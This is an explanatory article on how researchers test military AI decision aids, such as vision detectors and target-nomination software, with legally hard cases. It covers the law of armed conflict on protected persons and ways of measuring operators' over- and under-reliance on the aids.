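# Testing military AI decision aids on hard cases, and what the tests show about operator trust

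## Decision aids, protected persons and operator reliance

A military decision aid is software that gives an operator or commander a label, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. For example, a gunner in a shelter a few hundred metres from a checkpoint might control a gun remotely and watch over his colleagues through a camera. Software draws boxes round the people and objects in the video and labels each one. A man comes out of a cabin and walks towards the colleagues with something long and dark in his hands. He is holding a camera, but the software labels it "rifle".

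If the gunner follows the label, he may kill a civilian who threatens nobody. If he habitually disregards labels, the civilian lives, but on another day he may disregard a correct label because he thinks he sees a camera in a blurred picture, and a colleague may die as a result.

Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken was one of the researchers who staged scenes much like this for Australian officer cadets. She told Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, that they needed to find out how soldiers would deal with a system that calls something a gun when it might be a camera with a big lens. Armed forces have bought a lot of this software without knowing the answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the behavioural research on military users as limited, and most of it is recent.

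### From labels to target lists

Decision aids are older than modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. People write the program's rule, and the same input always produces the same output. The newer aids contain models that engineers have trained on large amounts of data rather than programmed with written rules.

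Vision AI, the simplest of these aids, draws boxes round people and objects in video and labels them, as in the gunner's case. More complex systems nominate targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined session with one. Analysts ask for targets in an area, and the software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts to produce a ranked list. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian damage. An analyst picks a target, and the software proposes aircraft and munitions for the strike. A person still authorises the attack, which separates all these aids from autonomous weapons, but the software has already determined which options that person sees.

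*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one type of military system often fails to apply to another. The same caution applies to experiments. A result about a gunner and a mislabelled camera is weak evidence about a staff officer with a ranked list, because the jobs are very different. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that words like "support" and "aid" assume the software helps, which is in dispute.

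Both ends of the range were in military use in 2026. The largest known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US armed forces. On its screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another tool proposes a weapon for each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September, up from about 50,000 in January. Palantir says that humans select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

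The evidence is thinner nearer the front line. TurbineOne's press release *U.S. Army Airborne Forces Employ Edge AI in Current Operations* (2026) claims that American troops deployed in the Middle East use the company's detection and classification software. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the US Army's own target recognition software for drones was still in trials. It had been tested with an operational unit, and a live flight test was still to come.

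### How a detector produces a label

A computer stores an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Engineers cannot write a rule that uses those numbers to determine whether a person is carrying a weapon. Instead, they collect thousands of images, have people draw a box around each object and name it, and use the labelled images to train a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights.

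Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, explain what a weight is using the equation of a straight line, *y = ax + b*. The weight *a* sets how much *x* influences *y*, and fitting the line means adjusting *a* until the line runs close to the known points. Training a detector works the same way, but with millions or even billions of weights. The training program compares the network's labels with the human ones, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

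For each box, the trained network produces a raw score for every class of object in its library. One common design then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

Here *zᵢ* is the raw score for class *i*, *pᵢ* is the confidence the screen displays, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the library holds only three classes, and the object in the man's hands gets a raw score of 2 for "rifle", 1 for "camera" and −1 for "phone". The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the shares are 71%, 26% and 4% (rounded). The screen shows "rifle, 71%".

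The 71% figure compares the object only with the other classes in the library. If "camera" were removed from the list and the other two scores stayed the same, the confidence in "rifle" would rise to 95%, although nothing in the picture had changed. The figure would mean "right 71 times in 100" only if somebody had checked the detector's scores against what the objects actually were, on footage like the gunner's.

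Someone must also set a threshold, the confidence below which the screen shows no label. The gunner sees "rifle" if the threshold is 50% but no label if it is 80%. A lower threshold produces more false labels and a higher one leaves more real rifles unlabeled, so whoever sets it is choosing which kind of mistake the operator will have to catch more often.

A display can give the operator more information than a single word. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) gives the example of a screen for officers guarding a camp. For a group of people moving east of the camp, the screen shows similar confidence scores for "playing" and "running" and a lower but still plausible score for "digging". The officer uses these scores and a close-up image to conclude that the people are children at play, though he could also have waited for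 more information. This example is a designer's illustration, not a test of how real officers use the scores.

Detectors can fail when new images differ from their training data, and war makes this problem worse because an enemy has every reason to look different. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that the best models often outperform people at specific image tasks when the new images closely match the training images, but that performance can fall quickly when they don't. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the same warning for decision aids in general. Even small deliberate changes can cause errors. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can lead a self-driving car to misidentify it.

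### Where the right answers come from

An experimenter needs a correct answer to score the gunner's decision against. In this research, that answer comes from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when its members may fire.

Under the basic rule of distinction, soldiers may attack enemy fighters and military objectives but may not direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects. The main written source is the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, under which civilians lose protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities. It is hard to decide what counts as a direct part, for instance when a civilian passes information to the enemy. Medical personnel are also protected, unless they step outside their medical role to commit acts harmful to the enemy.

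Fighters are also protected once they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), meaning that they are in the enemy's hands, have clearly shown that they mean to surrender, or are unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that they cannot defend themselves. They keep this protection as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The law forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by faking such a status, which is called perfidy, but the possibility of a fake still makes it harder to decide whether to attack someone who appears to be surrendering.

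Medics, ambulances and hospitals carry an emblem (the red cross, red crescent or red crystal) so that others can recognise them. The emblem only signals their protection, so a medic who has lost his armband is still protected. Software that relies on emblems could therefore miss protected people. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes training a model to recognise emblems in daylight and infrared images, but also observes that many people are protected because of their situation and carry no sign. For them, it suggests detecting the combatants instead and excluding everyone else.

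The law has a default of the same kind. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. States differ on how much doubt it takes. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. None of these texts expresses the required level of doubt as a percentage, so a gunner looking at "rifle, 71%" can't look up whether 71% is enough.

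Even a correct "rifle" label does not show that a person is a lawful target, because police officers carry rifles, and so do farmers in many war zones. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues told their cadets that civilians in the area carried weapons and that the order to fire required positive identification of hostile intent, which the boxes on the screen did not provide. In its opening remarks to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross insists that a human must judge whether a person is a lawful target. It considers a commander who relies on one aid's output alone unlikely to have met the duty to assess the available information.

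### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

People often use "trust" to mean two things that researchers need to separate. Trust, in the narrow sense, is what an operator believes or says about how dependable the aid is. Reliance is how much the aid's output changes what the operator does. A questionnaire can measure trust, but to detect reliance a researcher has to observe decisions and know what the operator would have done without the aid, since a gunner who spots the rifle himself and fires has not relied on the aid's label.

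Trust and reliance do not always go together. Dobos and colleagues suggest that some of their cadets may have thought the labels were probably accurate but still felt more comfortable going by their own eyes. Those cadets would have trusted the aid without relying on it, though the study did not establish that this happened. An operator may also rely on an aid he distrusts. If he has four seconds and a bad picture, he may follow it because he has nothing better. He may also follow it because the blame will not be his alone if things go wrong, which Dobos and colleagues call "moral buffering". So a survey in which soldiers say they are wary of AI does not show that they will overrule it.

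In a shoot-or-don't-shoot decision the aid is either right or wrong and the operator either follows it or overrules it, which leaves four outcomes:

| | Operator follows the aid | Operator overrules the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **Aid is wrong** | Over-reliance (commission or omission error) | Correct decision |

Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In a commission error, the operator acts on a false output. For example, the aid labels a man's camera a rifle, and the gunner shoots him. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the aid gave no alert. For example, the aid misses a real rifle, and the gunner lets the man carrying it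 walk up to the patrol. Lowering the detector's threshold creates more opportunities for commission errors and fewer for omission errors.

Under-reliance means disregarding the aid when it is right. Researchers call the corresponding tendency algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgement even over an aid with a better record. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry, however, found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while men in the control room reported it descending towards them. That looks at least partly like misreading the aid rather than overruling it. The case still shows that deference to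 such software is not the only way its use can lead to civilian deaths.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can each get either sort of person killed. A gunner who trusts a false "rifle" label kills a civilian, and so does one who overrules a correct "camera" label. Researchers therefore aim for calibrated reliance rather than simply less reliance. A calibrated operator follows the aid when it is likely to be right and overrules it when it is likely to be wrong. He can't know for certain which it is, so he has to judge from clues such as the quality of his own view, the confidence score and what he knows of the aid's weak spots. Even a well-calibrated operator will sometimes follow the aid when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right.

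There are three competing views on whether real operators come close to that. Optimists hold that the aid prevents mistakes because it picks out things a tired or hurried person would miss. Pessimists expect operators to defer to the aid's errors, even when what they see contradicts it. Dobos and colleagues raise a possibility both camps had overlooked, that operators ignore the aid and decide much as they would have without it.

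## How researchers build a hard case

To find out which of these views is right, researchers need scenes that give the operator some reason to consult the aid. In August 2024, after the first round of their cadet experiment, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the role players and their weapons had been so easy to see that the labels added nothing, so they darkened and blurred the footage for a second round. Bad footage is the easiest way to make a decision hard, but there are others.

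### Three sources of difficulty

A perceptual difficulty is one that a sharper picture or a closer look would resolve. For example, a camera with a long lens can look like a rifle, and many of the cadets shot the man holding the camera. Software can misread images too. Molloy, Huybers and colleagues warn in *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* that detectors can fail when soldiers have painted their weapons in unusual colours, and the US Army has issued instructions for doing so.

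A case can still be legally hard when the image is perfectly clear. For example, a man on a roof above a patrol is talking on a phone, and both the gunner and the software correctly identify the phone. Whether the gunner may shoot him depends on what he is saying, who is listening and how the law treats that conversation, none of which the camera records.

A deceptive difficulty arises when someone exploits the rules. For example, a fighter raises his hands because he knows that soldiers must not shoot a man who is surrendering, then uses the pause to get close. The gunner sees the hands clearly and may know the law well, but he doesn't know what the fighter is planning and often can only find out by waiting.

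Scenario writers can tell these difficulties apart by asking whether a sharper image, a fact from outside the frame, or a few more seconds would end the doubt. A clip that mixes them is hard to interpret. Suppose a gunner shoots the man on the roof in a blurred clip. The gunner may have mistaken the phone for a pistol, or he may have recognised the phone and wrongly decided that anyone who talks about the patrol is a lawful target. A correct "phone" label might prevent the first mistake but not the second.

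### Medics, emblems and the wounded

The most familiar hard case is a protected person whom the aid labels as a threat or fails to flag as protected. Developers have tried to build software that prevents this. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40*, a blog post about the cadet study, mentions systems that can recognise the Red Cross or a "hands-up" gesture. Athena AI, an Australian decision aid whose labels the cadet study imitated, is one such system. According to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), it checks for signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury, and alerts the operator that he cannot target the person or object. It can also detect whether someone is standing or lying down, according to *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023). None of these three sources gives an error rate.

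Even a perfect detector of this kind would give the gunner only part of what he needs to decide whether to fire. For example, an army medic wearing a red cross armband may also carry a rifle, because the First Geneva Convention allows medical personnel to carry arms to defend themselves and their patients. Software could label both the rifle and the red cross correctly, and the gunner should still hold fire unless the medic has stepped outside his medical role and joined the fighting. The armband doesn't show whether he has done so, or whether the man wearing it is a medic at all. Before attacking a hospital or other medical unit that the enemy is misusing, a force must normally also give a warning and allow a reasonable time for it to take effect, so one clip may not contain enough to justify firing.

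If a stretcher strap hides a medic's armband, the correct decision stays the same, but the aid's output changes. This is a particular problem with an aid that flags only what the operator must not attack, because the operator may start to treat a missing flag as permission to fire. A test of such an aid should include protected people the software has missed, as well as people it has wrongly labelled as threats.

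Visible signs are even less reliable when a soldier is wounded. Software can detect that a man is lying on the ground, but soldiers also lie down to shoot. Blood on his sleeve does not prove that he is protected from attack either, because a wounded fighter who is still firing remains a lawful target.

Article 41 of the first Additional Protocol covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. Designers who want to mark a shot at a wounded fighter as wrong therefore have to put enough evidence in the clip for a careful operator to recognise his condition. For example, his rifle could lie out of reach, and he could fail to react when somebody shouts at him. Without such signs, an enemy fighter lying behind a rifle looks like a man about to shoot, and firing at him is not wrong just because the designers know he is unconscious.

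### The civilian who may be an informant

Software can detect the man on the roof, his phone and perhaps which way he is looking. It cannot determine from the video whether he is directing mortar fire or telling his wife to stay indoors. Based on the video alone, the correct decision is to hold fire, because he must be treated as a civilian if there is doubt about his status, and a phone is not evidence of hostile intent.

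A civilian on the phone could lose his protection from attack if what he says counts as direct participation in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed three conditions that an act must meet to count, in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected objects. The harm must follow from the act in a single causal step, or from a coordinated operation that the act is an integral part of. And the act must be designed to support one side of the conflict against the other.

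Someone who passes on tactical targeting information meets these conditions. The Guidance discusses an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and uses a radio or mobile phone to send such information to an attacking air force. The attack depends on his message. The Guidance treats people who only collect non-tactical intelligence for an armed group as civilians who keep their protection.

Supporters of drawing the line this narrowly argue that almost everybody in a country at war contributes to it. If remote contributions were enough, a farmer who sells grain to the army would be a target. Critics reply that the one-step test misdescribes how attacks come about. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, objected in 2010 that it protects a civilian who assembles roadside bombs in a workshop. His objection can be extended to informants, because someone who spends a month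 recording when the guards change at a gate may contribute more to an attack than a lookout who makes one call.

Some authorities draw the line elsewhere. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court counted a person who collects intelligence on the army as taking a direct part in hostilities, whether or not the intelligence concerns those hostilities. The Pentagon's law of war manual counts relaying information of immediate use in combat as direct participation, which matches the ICRC's view of the lookout. But the manual also states that the United States has not accepted significant parts of the ICRC's Guidance.

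Another dispute concerns how long someone remains a lawful target. The man on the roof may be one while he directs fire, then regain protection once he has finished and gone home. Critics call this a "revolving door" because a person can lose and regain protection many times. The Guidance also recommends using no more force than necessary, which could mean capturing an informant where a patrol can safely do so. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, rejected that recommendation as legally incorrect.

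These disputes affect how a designer should build the case. Filming three different men would be a mistake, because viewers might react to their faces or movements. It would be better to use the same footage each time and change only the information that comes with it:

| What the accompanying intercept shows | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| He is giving a mortar team the patrol's position | The law permits an attack while he does so; the orders decide whether to fire |
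| He is telling a fighter which roads had checkpoints last week | Hold fire under the ICRC's approach; lawyers may disagree |
| He is asking his wife to stay indoors | Hold fire |

This is a poor test for vision AI, because "phone" is the right label in all three versions. It would suit an aid that combines video with intercepted messages and labels the man "probable spotter". Such an aid may mistranslate the call, or it may translate the call correctly but attach a label that assumes an answer to the legal question. An operator who has a good translation can catch a bad label, but he may have no way to tell when the translation itself is wrong.

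### Raised hands and what they conceal

Raised hands are a good target for a detector because the arms have a recognisable position and the label "hands up" describes something in the picture. Labelling the person "surrendering" requires an inference about intent, since people also raise their hands to wave, to signal to comrades or to shield their eyes.

False surrenders would be harder to detect, because a man who is faking tries to look like one who means it. If he succeeds, the training set contains nearly identical pictures with opposite labels, and the network has no basis for learning the difference. An aid could still detect signs associated with faking, such as a pistol under a jacket, but a man who really wants to surrender may be carrying one too.

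Two articles of the Protocol deal with the situation, and they depend on different facts. Article 37 bans perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to rely on a legal protection while intending to betray that confidence. Whether a man has committed perfidy therefore depends partly on what he intended. Feigning civilian status or surrender can qualify. Camouflage, decoys and false information are normally lawful ruses because they don't exploit the enemy's trust in legal protection.

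The gunner's duty under Article 41 depends on what he can recognise. The correct decision is therefore to hold fire while the man keeps his hands up and complies, even if the surrender later proves false. Once the man draws a weapon to attack, he loses any protection the gesture gave him, and the gunner may shoot. Suspecting that some surrenders are false doesn't entitle a force to refuse them all, because the Protocol also forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors.

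The Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War describes a false surrender that a gesture detector would have missed. Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their arms. When a Saudi patrol went forward to accept the surrender, other Iraqi soldiers hidden in buildings on both sides of the street opened fire. A detector using a camera pointed at the men with the flag would have correctly labeled the flag and the discarded weapons, but the hidden soldiers would have been outside the frame.

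### How the Athena AI team wrote its scenarios

Athena AI's developers began with scenarios from a former military legal officer of the Australian Defence Force. Roberson and colleagues write that the scenarios described difficult decisions to be made on limited intelligence, and the points that the law required the decision-maker to consider. Academic researchers, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed the scenarios. The team then used them to work out the first user interface and the rules that the software would have to apply.

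Moral philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and specialists in how people work with machines then met in workshops to discuss how AI could support the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and what that would look like in code. The workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months, taking account of the neural network's performance, changes in the law and advice from experts who assess the legality of weapons.

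The team also looked for ways the product might go wrong. Engineers, other staff and military personnel worked through the Data Ethics Canvas, a set of prompts from the Open Data Institute that led them to questions such as what happens if the system mislabels something. The risks they identified went into an ethical risk matrix, a table that lists each risk, the action needed to reduce it, the person responsible and the deadline. The team returns to it at every project milestone. A matrix like this could also supply test cases, since each row on mislabelling describes an error that the makers consider plausible.

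The process is a sensible way to design an aid, but it isn't evidence that the aid works. One of the article's authors works for Athena AI, and the article leaves a robust review of the design to later testing. The original scenarios would make a weak test because the team wrote the software's rules with them in mind. The aid could score well on them and still fail on unfamiliar cases. An evaluator would need new scenarios, preferably from a lawyer who had no part in the design.

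*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a guide that Australia's defence department published in 2021, includes parts of the project's approach. Roberson and colleagues took their own title from it. The guide drew on a workshop with more than 100 people from 45 organisations. It groups 20 topics under five facets: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The topics under law are protected symbols, surrender and de-escalation. For each project, managers can use a checklist, a risk matrix and a more formal plan for legal and ethical assurance.

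In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) were the first to formally apply the Method, using it on an imagined system that would let one operator control many uncrewed vehicles. They compared the design with each of the 20 topics and wrote a hypothetical scenario about each significant ethical risk they found. The seven scenarios included ones on conflicting information, flawed data sets and overriding the system.

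The Athena team's legal officer started from decisions that are hard for soldiers, whereas Gaetjens and colleagues started from weaknesses in a system. A test of reliance needs scenarios that combine a hard decision with a realistic system error. If the decision is easy, the operator can ignore the aid and still decide well. If the aid makes an error that no real detector would make, researchers learn little about real use from the operator's reaction.

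No collection of scenarios will cover a whole battlefield. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a military environment, partly because civilians move in and out. They also note that a system's use can change after its legal review. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. Scenarios written for the original use, such as finding a vehicle in video, would not have tested how well analysts decide whether to accept that vehicle as a target.

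### Which cases operators have faced

Of the hard cases, only the misclassified protected person has clearly been tested in a published experiment with military participants, and mainly in its simplest form. The 2024 cadet study used two series of 12 clips. In one, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Each combination appeared with a correct label, an incorrect label and no label. The civilians with cameras and phones were protected people whom the aid might misidentify, but the researchers did not vary emblems, wounds or gestures of surrender.

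The 2023 pilot study came closer to the case of the medic. Molloy and colleagues describe role players acting out scenes with weapons and protected symbols. Dobos and colleagues mention that the team made its own red cross flag for experiments with the software, because only the ICRC may formally issue a real one. But the pilot was a weak test of the aid. According to McLaughlin, participants went through the scenarios without the aid on one day and with it on the next. Practice could therefore explain any change in their decisions just as well as the labels could.

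The informant and the feigned surrender are still proposals, and no published experiment appears to have tested either on operators with a decision aid. The 2024 clips included people with phones, but the researchers always counted holding fire as correct and gave the cadets no reason to think that a caller might be an informant directing an attack. Some participants complained that the enemy was always obvious and openly hostile. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend adding ethically ambiguous scenes and people who hide their hostile intentions. Both proposed cases would fit that recommendation.

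A related project may produce more hard cases. The University of New South Wales, where the cadet study's researchers work, announced a contract with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for a project called Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems (UNSW, 2025). Deane-Peter Baker, who co-wrote the cadet study, leads it. The DARPA programme behind the project aims to create benchmarks for how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations. Because these benchmarks test the machine, learning about reliance would require researchers to show the same situations to human operators, with and without the machine's answers.

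### Turning a feigned surrender into clips

A feigned surrender could be tested with the same method as the camera and the rifle. In one possible script, a man in enemy uniform comes out of a doorway with his hands above his head and walks towards two friendly soldiers. Twelve seconds into the clip, he lowers his right hand to his belt. One second later, the object in his hand becomes visible. In the genuine surrender, it is a radio, which he drops on the ground. In the feigned one, it is a pistol, which he points at the soldiers.

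Both versions should use the same footage up to the moment when his hand moves. If the actor walked more slowly or looked more nervous when he was faking, participants could learn to spot the acting. When the object appears, the aid draws a box round it and either labels it correctly, labels it wrongly or shows nothing:

| What the man does | Right label | Wrong label | No label | Correct decision |
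|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrenders and drops a radio | "radio" | "pistol" | no box | Hold fire throughout |
| Fakes a surrender and draws a pistol | "pistol" | "radio" | no box | Hold fire until he draws, then fire |

These six clips become 12 if the researchers make a clear and a blurred version of each. The wrong labels are plausible, since a radio and a pistol are both dark objects that fit in a hand, and they are wrong about something visible. If the aid displayed "surrendering" over the man who is faking, researchers would struggle to classify the label as right or wrong, because it would match his gesture but not his intention. They could study that problem separately by showing one group the label "hands up" and another the label "surrendering" over identical footage.

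If researchers show only these 12 clips, participants will soon expect a trick, because half of the surrenders are false. A sensible participant will also stop paying attention to the labels, because four of the eight are wrong. Half the labels were also wrong in the 2024 cadet study, where eight of the 24 clips were labelled correctly and eight incorrectly. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the aid right 80% of the time in future studies. Adding 12 ordinary clips with correct labels would achieve that here, because 16 of the 20 labels would then be right. If none of the added clips contained a false surrender, the share of clips with one would fall from half to a quarter. At about 20 seconds each, all 24 clips would take about eight minutes to watch, plus time for questions.

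Designers write down the ground truth before anyone takes part: what the man is holding, what he intends, and the second at which each relevant thing becomes visible. They then check the finished footage against that record frame by frame. Lawyers use the record to determine the correct decision for each part of the clip. The record includes the man's intention because the actor needs to know it, but the lawyers have to judge the gunner on what was visible when he fired.

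The score therefore has to account for when the gunner fires. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the participant shot someone with a rifle or gun and did not shoot someone with a camera or phone. Under that rule, a gunner who fired after six seconds, while the man was walking forward with his hands up, would get a point in the false surrender for shooting an armed enemy, even though, as far as the gunner could tell, the man was surrendering. So a shot before the object appears should count as wrong in both versions, and a shot after it appears should count as correct only if it is a pistol.

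Holding fire is correct while the man is surrendering because the law requires it. Once he attacks, the law permits the gunner to fire but does not oblige him to. Firing is then correct because the gunner's orders are to protect his colleagues, so the briefing has to make those orders clear.

### When the lawyers disagree

Competent lawyers could disagree about one second of the feigned surrender, when the man has lowered his hand to his belt but nobody can see what he is reaching for. One lawyer may argue that the gunner has to wait for a weapon or some other hostile act. Another may reply that a man who reaches for his belt at that distance is no longer clearly expressing surrender, and that a gunner who waits may see a colleague die.

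To find such disagreements early, researchers could ask several lawyers to judge every clip separately, without discussing it and without seeing the aid's labels, which might influence them too. The percentage of clips on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two lawyers each judge 40 clips, answer "hold fire" for 28 of them and agree on 30. That is 75% agreement, but two people who each chose "hold fire" at random 70% of the time would agree on 58% of clips (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

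*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Here it gives (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An answer key with a value that low would be a weak basis for calling an operator's decisions errors.

Researchers can sometimes resolve the disagreement by changing the clip. The two lawyers may agree if one of the friendly soldiers shouts "Keep your hands up!" just before the man reaches for his belt, or if the editors cut the gap to a fraction of a second. But removing every disputed moment would also remove the legal difficulty that the researchers wanted to study, and move the set back towards obvious cases.

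Researchers can also take the correct answer from the rules of engagement. A force can order its gunners not to fire until they see a weapon, even where the law might allow them to fire earlier. The test then has a clear answer, but it measures whether gunners follow that order. An army with different rules could not assume that its own gunners would make the same errors.

Researchers can also keep a disputed clip without scoring operators' decisions as right or wrong. The lawyers may disagree about whether to shoot the man with the checkpoint information, but researchers can still measure whether the label "probable spotter" makes operators more likely to shoot him. If 30% of operators fire without the label and 50% fire with it, the label has raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

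## How reliance is measured

Comparing operators' decisions on the same scene with and without a label, as in the "probable spotter" case, shows how much the label changes what they do. Many studies report a simpler number, the agreement rate, which is the share of an operator's decisions that match the aid's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and eight of them reported the agreement rate.

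An operator can have a high agreement rate without ever looking at the aid. Suppose a gunner ignores the aid's labels and decides correctly on 90% of clips, while the aid is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the only choices are firing and holding fire, the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 74% of clips (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Using agreement to measure reliance would wrongly suggest that this gunner relied heavily on the aid. The agreement rate also tends to rise when the picture gets clearer, which is when the gunner needs the aid least.

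### Subtracting what operators do alone

To measure reliance, researchers can show the same clip to comparable operators with a wrong label, a right label and no label, and then subtract:

*harmful reliance = error rate with a wrong label − error rate with no label*

*helpful reliance = success rate with a right label − success rate with no label*

In a hypothetical test, 30% of operators shoot a man holding a camera when the screen shows no label, 45% shoot him when it shows "rifle" and 18% shoot him when it shows "camera". Harmful reliance is 15 percentage points (45 − 30), and helpful reliance is 12 points (30 − 18). Without the unlabelled clip, a researcher might blame the false label for every shot fired when the screen showed "rifle", although about two-thirds of them would probably have happened anyway.

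Many published figures for over-reliance don't include this subtraction. Raees and Papangelis report that ten of their 22 studies used what they call the traditional view, in which a wrong final decision after wrong advice counts as over-reliance even if the person had already made the same mistake alone.

Both measures depend on the difficulty of the clip. If 96% of operators correctly hold fire without a label, helpful reliance can't exceed four percentage points. Both are also averages, so opposite reactions can cancel out. A false "rifle" label might persuade some operators to shoot and make others look harder at the object, and the measured effect would be close to zero even though the label influenced nearly everyone.

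A true "no label" condition is also hard to create. If the aid labels some clips in a session and leaves others blank, an operator may assume that a blank screen means the software found no weapon, and so treat it as advice. Researchers can get a cleaner baseline by running a separate session in which they tell participants that the aid is off, and having half the participants do that session first.

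Reliance also needs a separate score for each label. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, gives the example of a system that tells friends from enemies. Reliance on "friendly" differs from reliance on "unknown", because an unknown soldier may not be a friend. In the gunner's case, an average over false "rifle" and false "camera" labels would not show which misleads operators more.

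### Deciding before and after the advice

Researchers can also ask each operator to decide twice. A gunner, for example, watches a clip and says whether he would fire, then sees the software's label and confirms or changes his decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this judge-advisor design to research on how people use advice from other people. Kahn and colleagues used the design at West Point, the US Army's academy, where cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile.

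The design yields a switch rate, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula:

*switch rate = decisions changed to match the aid / first decisions that differed from the aid*

The formula leaves out cases where the first decision already matched the advice, because nobody can tell from an unchanged decision whether the advice mattered. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when it and the human disagree.

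With only two options, one side of every disagreement is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this to sort disagreements into four outcomes:

| First decision | Aid's advice | Operator switches | Operator doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Aid corrects the mistake | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Operator correctly overrules the aid |

A switch rate of 60% could be good or bad, depending on how often the advice that participants switched to was right. *Knowing About Knowing* therefore reports two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that participants correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that they keep after wrong advice.

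Readers also need to check which trials a percentage is based on. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of 516 trials, but the advice was right in some of those trials. Their statistical model, which they restricted to trials with wrong advice, estimates the cadets' rate at 8.3%. Comparing the 3.9% with another study's error rate under wrong advice would make the cadets look about twice as resistant to wrong advice as they were.

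Guo and colleagues separate two reasons an operator may do badly, which even a rate with the right denominator doesn't distinguish. He may follow the aid too often or too rarely overall (reliance loss), or follow it about as often as he should but on the wrong occasions (discrimination loss). They calculate how well an ideally rational person would do with the same information, and how well that person would do if forced to follow the aid exactly as often as the operator did. The gap between those two scores is the reliance loss, and the gap between the second score and the operator's own is the discrimination loss.

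During training, telling an operator to trust the aid more could reduce a reliance loss, but it won't help him recognise which labels are wrong. Guo and colleagues also measure the losses by their consequences rather than by counting switches. If the operator and the aid are both guessing, it makes little difference whether he follows the aid.

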